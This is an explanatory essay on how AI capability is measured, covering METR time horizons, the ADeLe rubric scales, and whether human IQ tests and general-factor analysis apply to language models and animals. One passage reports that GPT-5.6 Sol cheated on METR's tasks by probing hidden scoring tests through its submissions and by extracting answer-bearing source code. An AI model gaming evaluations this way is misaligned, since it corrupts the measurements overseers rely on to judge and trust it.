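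Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on how much reliability someone needs. A programmer who checks every result might accept a 50% success rate. For 99% success, the same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure extrapolates far beyond the two known points. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

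The shallow slope also makes the horizon sensitive to small errors in the estimated success rate. If Opus 4.5's true success rate at 289 minutes were 55% rather than 50%, its 50% horizon would be about 407 minutes, or 41% longer.

### How certain the horizons are

METR gave a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's time horizon on the older tasks. It then enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, which moved the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729. Changing the software that runs the tests had a smaller effect. On the same tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

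The new tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth over a year from about 10-fold to about 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without a strict rule for choosing them.

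The human times are another source of error. METR averages only successful attempts and uses estimates where it has no reliable human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because averaging only the successes underestimates the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

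The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon would double, but the rate of growth would stay the same. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless the errors grow with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule this out, since METR may have assigned its best people to the hardest tasks.

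### Beyond 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, the point where its success curve crosses 50% lies beyond most of the data, and a few results on long tasks can move that point by many hours.

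Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a further problem in June. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests used to score it (METR, 2026). In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon is about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

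Counting a cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding loopholes, which is a different ability. The horizons calculated under these two scoring rules differ by a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

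On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

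### Time horizons and real work

METR can score most of its original tasks automatically, and each is clear enough for a newcomer to attempt. But much paid work depends on knowing the project and the people involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks at the company without help.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
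|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. Some of the change may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may have delegated different work as the models improved. Success rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

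Naam estimates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about what AI can do.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then take one of METR's professionals 160 minutes. This would reduce the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four, which are still large. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of job an employer can safely hand over to an AI, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

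### ADeLe

ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the method behind Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales of demand, uses written rubrics to rate how difficult questions are, without timing people or comparing models. The researchers wrote a rubric for each scale that describes every level and gives three example questions per level. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, making 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's.

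In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds, because answering it requires keeping track of her false belief, and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Cs are Ds might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

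Eleven scales cover abilities like these and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring better thinking. These are how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and its volume. For example, a model that gets 95% of simple additions right will succeed only about 60% of the time if each question contains ten additions and all ten answers must be correct. Its score would fall by 35 percentage points, although the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou and colleagues also rate how easy the answer is to guess, because a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one that requires the same reasoning.

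To find a model's ability on a scale, researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand and read off the level at which success falls to about half. Unlike a value on the Epoch index, this score doesn't depend on which other models they tested. It also lets them explain a failure. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

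Zhou and colleagues train a small program on the ratings and the model's past results to make better predictions. They report that it predicts success on individual questions better than two other methods, one that uses numerical summaries of the text and one that retrains a language model to make the forecasts. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training. Testing on unfamiliar tasks is the right approach because users usually want to know about work that no benchmark includes. The 15 models tested included OpenAI's o1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have overtaken, so someone should repeat the study with current models.

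Success also depends on propensities, meaning tendencies such as caution or recklessness, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth $15 on average and the third only $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even if both can calculate these averages. Combining propensities with abilities predicted the models' results better than either did alone. Sol's cheating might be a propensity of this kind, which a scale of ability alone wouldn't capture well.

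### Comparing the three scales

A task can be hard on one scale and easy on another. Copying the figures from 1,000 paper forms into a spreadsheet would take a person days, and ADeLe would rate it high on volume but low on reasoning.

| | Epoch index | Time horizon | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a task difficult | Models tend to fail it | People take a long time over it | It rates high on written scales |
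| Whether equal steps mean equal gains | If the ability curve fits at every level | For doublings, if the slope is the same for every model | If the rubrics' levels are evenly spaced |
| Speed | No | No | No |
| Breadth | Blended into one number | Mostly software tasks | Shown as a profile |
| Quality | Mixed with knowledge and computation | Mixed with knowledge and computation | Partly separated from knowledge |

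The choice of unit can make the same progress look steady or explosive. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year is then 2.8 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by seven. If the slope stays at Opus 4.5's 0.405, those 2.8 doublings would raise success on a task of fixed length from 50% to about 76%. All three figures describe the same year of progress, but people who hear only about the sevenfold growth may expect a much greater change in daily use than people who hear only about the higher success rate.

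None of the scales measures speed. Although a model's time horizon is given in hours, running the model on chips twice as fast doesn't change it, because the hours are how long the tasks take a person. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out processing speed because they don't think it reveals much about AI systems.

ADeLe is the only one of the three measures that can show a gain in breadth directly. A company could raise its model's time horizon by training it only on programming, and the result would look the same as a broad improvement. The same training would raise the model's scores on only some of ADeLe's scales.

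It also comes closest to measuring quality, because it separates reasoning from knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. But those models also write far more before they answer. To find out whether they think better or only for longer, an evaluator would have to limit every model to the same amount of computation and plot the curves again.

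## Whether the same concepts and tests fit people, animals and machines

Limiting every model to the same amount of computation would make it easier to compare models with each other, but many claims about AI compare a model with people. A company may say its chatbot reasons as well as a doctoral student, or a newspaper may report the chatbot's IQ. Such claims assume that one test can measure the same ability in a brain and a computer program.

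### The argument for a common test

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An ability is a matter of what a person or system can achieve, not of how they achieve it.
2. People and machines can attempt the same tasks.
3. Therefore, a person and a machine with equal scores have equal ability.

Burnell and colleagues define their ten faculties by what a system does rather than how it does it, citing the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between the two. For example, psychologists divide human memory into short-term and long-term memory, but these are mechanisms of the brain, and an AI system may have nothing like them. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They accept that equal scores may not show equal ability, because a task may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to test, or a system may have seen the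 questions before.

### Whether it matters how the work gets done

Gignac and Szodorai think human and artificial intelligence are different kinds of construct. They call artificial intelligence computational rather than psychological, because it doesn't come from human cognitive or emotional processes. But their two definitions differ only in this respect, so a tester would set the same kind of task under either one.

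Gignac and Szodorai use the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to show why the process might still matter. The player has to move a stack of blocks from one peg to another without placing a larger block on a smaller one. People get no advice on strategy, so they have to work out a plan. OOPS, a program from 2004, solved the puzzle with the help of built-in instructions for organising the problem, so Gignac and Szodorai regard its success as closer to achievement than to intelligence. Hernández-Orallo similarly suggests that Deep Blue's designers, rather than the machine itself, beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

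Someone who works out a plan for the Tower of Hanoi and a program given a ready-made plan can get the same score, despite an important difference in ability. A tester could find this difference without looking inside the program by giving both another puzzle. The person could probably work out a new plan, while the program might fail. It is therefore reasonable to define ability by achievement, as long as the ability covers a wide class of tasks and the test samples that class well.

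Insisting on human-like processes can also lead to mistakes. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) examined earlier suggestions that visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms, and found that these mechanisms might not be necessary. A tester who required a machine to process images as the brain does could wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

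### Whether people and machines get the same task

The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance is close to the one between ability and performance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the example of a person who can't read a page because her view is blocked, though she still has the capacity to read.

In 2020 Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that a score may not reflect competence, because testers give the task to people and machines in different ways. Several of these differences are hard to avoid. The paper also cites work by Hu and Frank, who showed that the extra demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

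| | Person | Animal | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reads or hears them | Has to learn the task from rewards | Receives them as text |
| Senses | Sees the words and pictures | Depends on the species | Receives text directly, as numbered fragments |
| Memory during the test | Has to remember earlier moves | Has to remember earlier moves | Often has a full record of earlier moves |
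| Earlier exposure | Publishers restrict access to the items | Depends on earlier experiments | May have trained on similar items |
| Tiredness | Tires | Tires | Doesn't tire |

These differences can favour either the model or the person. Burnell and colleagues describe receiving text directly as an easier version of reading, because the model doesn't have to pick out letters and words on a page. But the text fragments it receives often contain several letters, which helps explain why models have had trouble with spelling. A model may therefore misspell a word because of a problem with perception rather than language.

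Earlier exposure is a particular problem for the pattern puzzles known as Raven's matrices. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study in which people took an advanced version three times, about 45 days apart. They got about two more of the 36 questions right when they retook it, but later research found that the gain came from familiarity with the test and better strategies, not from better reasoning. Some AI systems have had much more exposure, because developers trained them specifically on Raven-type problems. According to one review, the 60 problems in the standard test were too few to train on.

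People also bring knowledge that a machine may lack. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* compares a program that recognises pedestrians with a driver who looks out for them. The program may have no information about what street signs mean, while the driver can't set aside her other knowledge of streets.

Testers can remove some of these differences by giving people and models the same instructions, examples and tools, writing new questions, and letting people take breaks. But they can't remove a person's knowledge of streets or find out everything a model was trained on. Even when they can make the conditions equal, they have to decide whether to use the person's conditions or the model's.

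### Matrices, hidden tokens and card sorting

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models. One was Raven's matrices, with 140 problems in pictures and 200 in text. On the text problems, the results depended on whether test-takers chose from eight answers or wrote their own.

| | Choosing an answer | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (nine for each format) | 43% | 44% |
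| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the average person in one format and worse in the other. Whether it was judged to reason better than people would therefore depend on the test's format, which seems to have little to do with reasoning.

In the spatial memory test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that weren't avoidable mistakes. Someone who finds every token but makes four such mistakes in 40 guesses scores 0.9.

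A language model keeps no memory from one turn to the next, so the researchers gave it a record of its earlier moves. The 11 human participants averaged 0.90 without a record and 0.98 with one. Giving models the record therefore removes much of what makes the test hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge this and say their version tests only how well a model uses the information, not how well it retains it.

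Even with the record, several models scored near zero on the hardest picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when it also got a description in words. The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, whereas models struggle to use information they already have. However, GPT-5 may have misread the pictures. The description would then have helped by making clear which boxes were open, and the low score would be weak evidence of how well GPT-5 could use that information. The researchers found that the better models' errors were mostly failures to keep track of the game, but misreading a picture could also lead a model to open the wrong box.

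In the card-sorting test, the player has to discover whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes after five correct matches in a row. The models did best on this test, and more of them reached the human range.

Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether models did badly on the same versions of the tests as people. Two people's patterns of scores typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's pattern correlated with the human one at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. These figures are rough because there were so few human participants. Still, a model that does well on the versions people find hard and badly on the easier ones could get the same average score as a person while having quite different abilities.

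### What a human test measures in a machine

An IQ test contains a tiny sample of the mental tasks people do. It is useful because people who do well on the sample tend to do well on other tasks too, but a machine that does well on it may not.

Hernández-Orallo describes a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 to solve several types of question they had seen in IQ tests. Its average score over 12 tests was about 96, close to the human average. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine of them, and 59, 60 and 84 on the others. Sanghi and Dowe said that the program wasn't intelligent. A person with an IQ of 96 can hold a conversation and learn a new job, while this program could only answer certain kinds of test question.

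After IBM's Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test. He offered to have intelligence researchers put together a set of tests for Watson. Programmers could see the types of question beforehand at the first level but not at the second. Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed the second level.

Sanghi and Dowe's program would presumably fail at that level, so keeping the question types secret is an improvement. Hernández-Orallo objects that the examiners might look for tests that are especially hard for machines, and replace them whenever a machine succeeded. The examiners could avoid this by agreeing on a large pool of tests in advance and drawing from it at random. But they would still need to check a machine's good result against its performance on other kinds of work, because the tests in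 the pool were validated only on people.

A digit-memory score can mean different things in people and language models. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits. In people, working memory and fluid reasoning share about half their variance, so a person's score gives some indication of their reasoning ability. A language model can often copy a much longer list because the digits are still in its prompt. Its score depends partly on how much text the prompt can hold, a limit that Gignac and Szodorai compare to human short-term memory.

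In people, too, a high test score can fail to reflect general ability. Gignac and Szodorai describe a college student, DD, who could repeat 106 digits after about 600 hours of practice. They also cite a study in which digit training did not even improve people's memory for letters. A high score on a digit test is normally a sign of general ability, but practice had changed what DD's record-breaking score meant. Measurement invariance therefore does not hold between DD and an untrained student, and it would be surprising if it held between that student and a language model.

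### Language models on the Wechsler scales

Researchers have given language models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. People who take this test define words, explain how two things are alike, answer general knowledge questions, repeat digits and solve visual puzzles. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models tested in 2024 reached the top human levels in verbal comprehension.

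A large vocabulary is good evidence of intelligence in people partly because they have to work out the meanings of most words from a limited amount of reading and conversation. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, probably including many dictionaries. Its high score on a vocabulary test shows that it knows what the words mean, but is weaker evidence than a person's score that it could work out the meaning of a new one.

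The same review calls claims of human-like ability potentially misleading, because the models' results got much worse when researchers changed the tasks. In one experiment it cites, by Lewis and Mitchell, models had trouble with letter patterns when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. Someone who can solve a puzzle only with the normal alphabet may be remembering similar puzzles instead of understanding the rule. But these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

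*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a more recent attempt, in which clinical psychologists scored the answers of successive models by the usual Wechsler rules. The researchers turned the questions into text or images and tested verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning and working memory. They left out tasks that require drawing or handwriting, and didn't measure processing speed, the fourth area on the Wechsler scale. They also developed a separate set of tests for AI. These don't require drawing or handwriting, but they lack the century of research that links scores on human tests to anything outside the test.

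### The claim that human tests break down

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and argues that human intelligence tests can't meaningfully measure language models. He gave models questions on four of the abilities in CHC theory and marked the answers in two ways: by requiring an exact match with the expected answer, and by having a language model judge whether the main idea was correct. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, and Reddy concluded that applying CHC theory to language models is a "category error".

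However, the results look more like faulty marking than a discovery about machines. The table compares two of his models.

| | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (judge's marks) | 79% | 67% |
| Knowledge | 62% | 36% |
| Mathematics | 86% | 80% |
| Reading and writing | 80% | 66% |
| **IQ** | **85.0** | **121.4** |

Claude 3 Opus did better in every area but got an IQ 36 points lower. A second way of calculating IQ gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 80.7 instead of 121.4. To convert marks into IQs, Reddy needed the average and spread of human scores on the same questions, but he doesn't say where these figures or the questions came from.

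The paper's summary reports exact-match marks close to zero on the knowledge questions, but its tables show 100% for every model. Reddy calculates that eight models had about one chance in 10^120 of all getting full marks on 50 questions, and calls this impossible. But his calculation treats each answer as a coin toss, and models can reliably answer questions such as what the capital of France is. The more likely explanation is a mistake in the marking program, since the judge gave the same answers between 25% and 62%. The judge's printed instructions also award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers, though this may just be a misprint.

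Reddy does identify one real problem, which is that exact-match marking penalises models for their tendency to give long answers. It marks "The capital of France is Paris" as wrong if the expected answer is "Paris". But a talkative person would lose marks in the same way, and a better marking rule solves the problem for both.

There is better evidence that CHC theory fits models poorly, since Ilić and Gignac couldn't find its broad abilities as separate factors in their sample of models. Kearns also points out that model size, which may explain much of the general factor in machines, has no counterpart in human samples. These results are a good reason not to assume that a model's abilities divide up as a person's do, but it can still be meaningful to say that a model solved 60% of a set of matrices.

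### General factors in animals

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in animals, which can't read instructions. Hernández-Orallo explains that testers use rewards instead, and that the same test may need very different equipment for a dolphin and a bonobo. Critics once called some animal tests "chimpocentric" because researchers had designed them around chimpanzees, just as they had designed earlier tests around people.

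*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports that studies have found a general factor in primates, mice, dogs and some birds, and that it typically accounts for about 40% of the variance. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) chose pigeons because researchers often give them tasks similar to those given to people and other primates. They point out that researchers can do experiments on the causes of the general factor in animals that would not be feasible in people.

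But much of the evidence is weak. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, looked at three earlier studies that each reported 15 correlations between tasks. Of these 45 correlations, 26 were below 0.25, which is about half the usual average in people. Such studies typically tested fewer than 20 animals. Even with 20, two unrelated tasks would show a correlation of at least 0.25, positive or negative, more than a quarter of the time. A first component that explains 40% of the variance is also weak evidence if there were only a few tasks, because five tasks with an average correlation of 0.25 would produce one that large.

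Some results from primates are evidence against a single general ability. *A Modular Mind* describes a study that tested children and chimpanzees on 15 kinds of physical and social task. A single factor could not account for the differences among the chimpanzees. In another study, of macaques and baboons, the species differed in particular abilities rather than in a general one.

A general factor may not have the same cause in every species where it appears. Animals may rely more on learning which action brings a reward, while people often look for a rule. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the common factor it found in dogs as only a statistical construct for now. The study began looking for outside evidence by checking whether dogs with higher scores also explored more.

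A general factor describes only differences within a group, so finding one in pigeons wouldn't show how intelligent pigeons are compared with people, even if it had the same cause in both. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that psychologists also usually estimate ability relative to the population they tested, so estimates from two populations aren't properly comparable even if both took the same tests. The concept of a general factor can therefore apply to people, pigeons and AI models without putting them on one scale.

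### Scales that don't depend on a population

One response is to define difficulty without looking at who succeeds. Hernández-Orallo describes the C-test, in which a computer generates series of letters and calculates how hard each one is from the length of a program that could produce it and the time that program would take.

| Series | Calculated difficulty | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | 9 | m |
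| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | 12 | g |

The easier series moves forward three letters at a time. The harder one alternates between two series, one going backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other moving forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). The difficulty of each series is calculated without using people's results. People did worse on series with a higher calculated difficulty, and those who did well on the series also tended to do well on IQ tests.

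However, a scale of this kind doesn't establish what a score means. The C-test's questions resemble those in IQ tests, and Sanghi and Dowe had shown that a simple program could answer such questions. This ended hopes that the C-test could measure general intelligence in machines.

Researchers then tried interactive tasks with rewards, which need no written instructions. They gave the same tasks, through different interfaces, to people and to Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from rewards. The results made sense for people alone and for Q-learning alone, but comparing the two didn't show that people are far more capable. Everyone agrees that they are, so a test of general intelligence should have shown it. Hernández-Orallo suggests that the tasks were too simple and involved no social behaviour.

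This failure doesn't rule out a common scale. ADeLe's written rubrics also define difficulty without referring to a particular population, and they cover many more kinds of task. But any new scale should have to pass the same check of giving sensible results in comparisons where the answer is already clear.

### An IQ for a machine

An IQ score ranks a person against others of a similar age, so a tester who gives a machine an IQ score has to choose an age group to compare it with. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), which tested models on the Wechsler scale, used the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

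A model's IQ can depend a lot on which age group's norms are used. Suppose a model solves 30 puzzles, while people in their late twenties solve 26 on average and people in their late seventies solve 20. If the standard deviation is 5 in both groups, the model's IQ is 112 by the younger group's norms and 130 by the older group's.

Like any average, an overall IQ can also hide uneven results. A model that scored 140 on verbal tests and 60 on visual ones would average 100, although a gap that wide would be extremely unusual in a person.

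Scores far above the human average are hard to interpret because IQ ranks a test-taker against other people. In a norm group of 2,000 people, the best score corresponds to an IQ of about 150, so there is no basis in that group for interpreting a higher score. Even if everyone in the world took the test, the best score among eight billion people would correspond to an IQ of about 195, and there would be no human scores above that to compare a machine's with.

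People nevertheless imagine future AI systems with IQs in the thousands. A tester could produce such a number today by ignoring rank and using the formula Reddy applied, which adds 15 points for each standard deviation above the human average. Suppose the average person repeats seven digits, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A program that repeats 1,000 digits is 662 standard deviations above average, so its IQ on this test is 10,030. By the same formula, DD's 106 digits give him an IQ of 1,090.

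Neither number indicates how well the program or DD would handle an unfamiliar problem. "Repeats 1,000 digits" is more informative than "has an IQ of 10,030" because it at least specifies the task.
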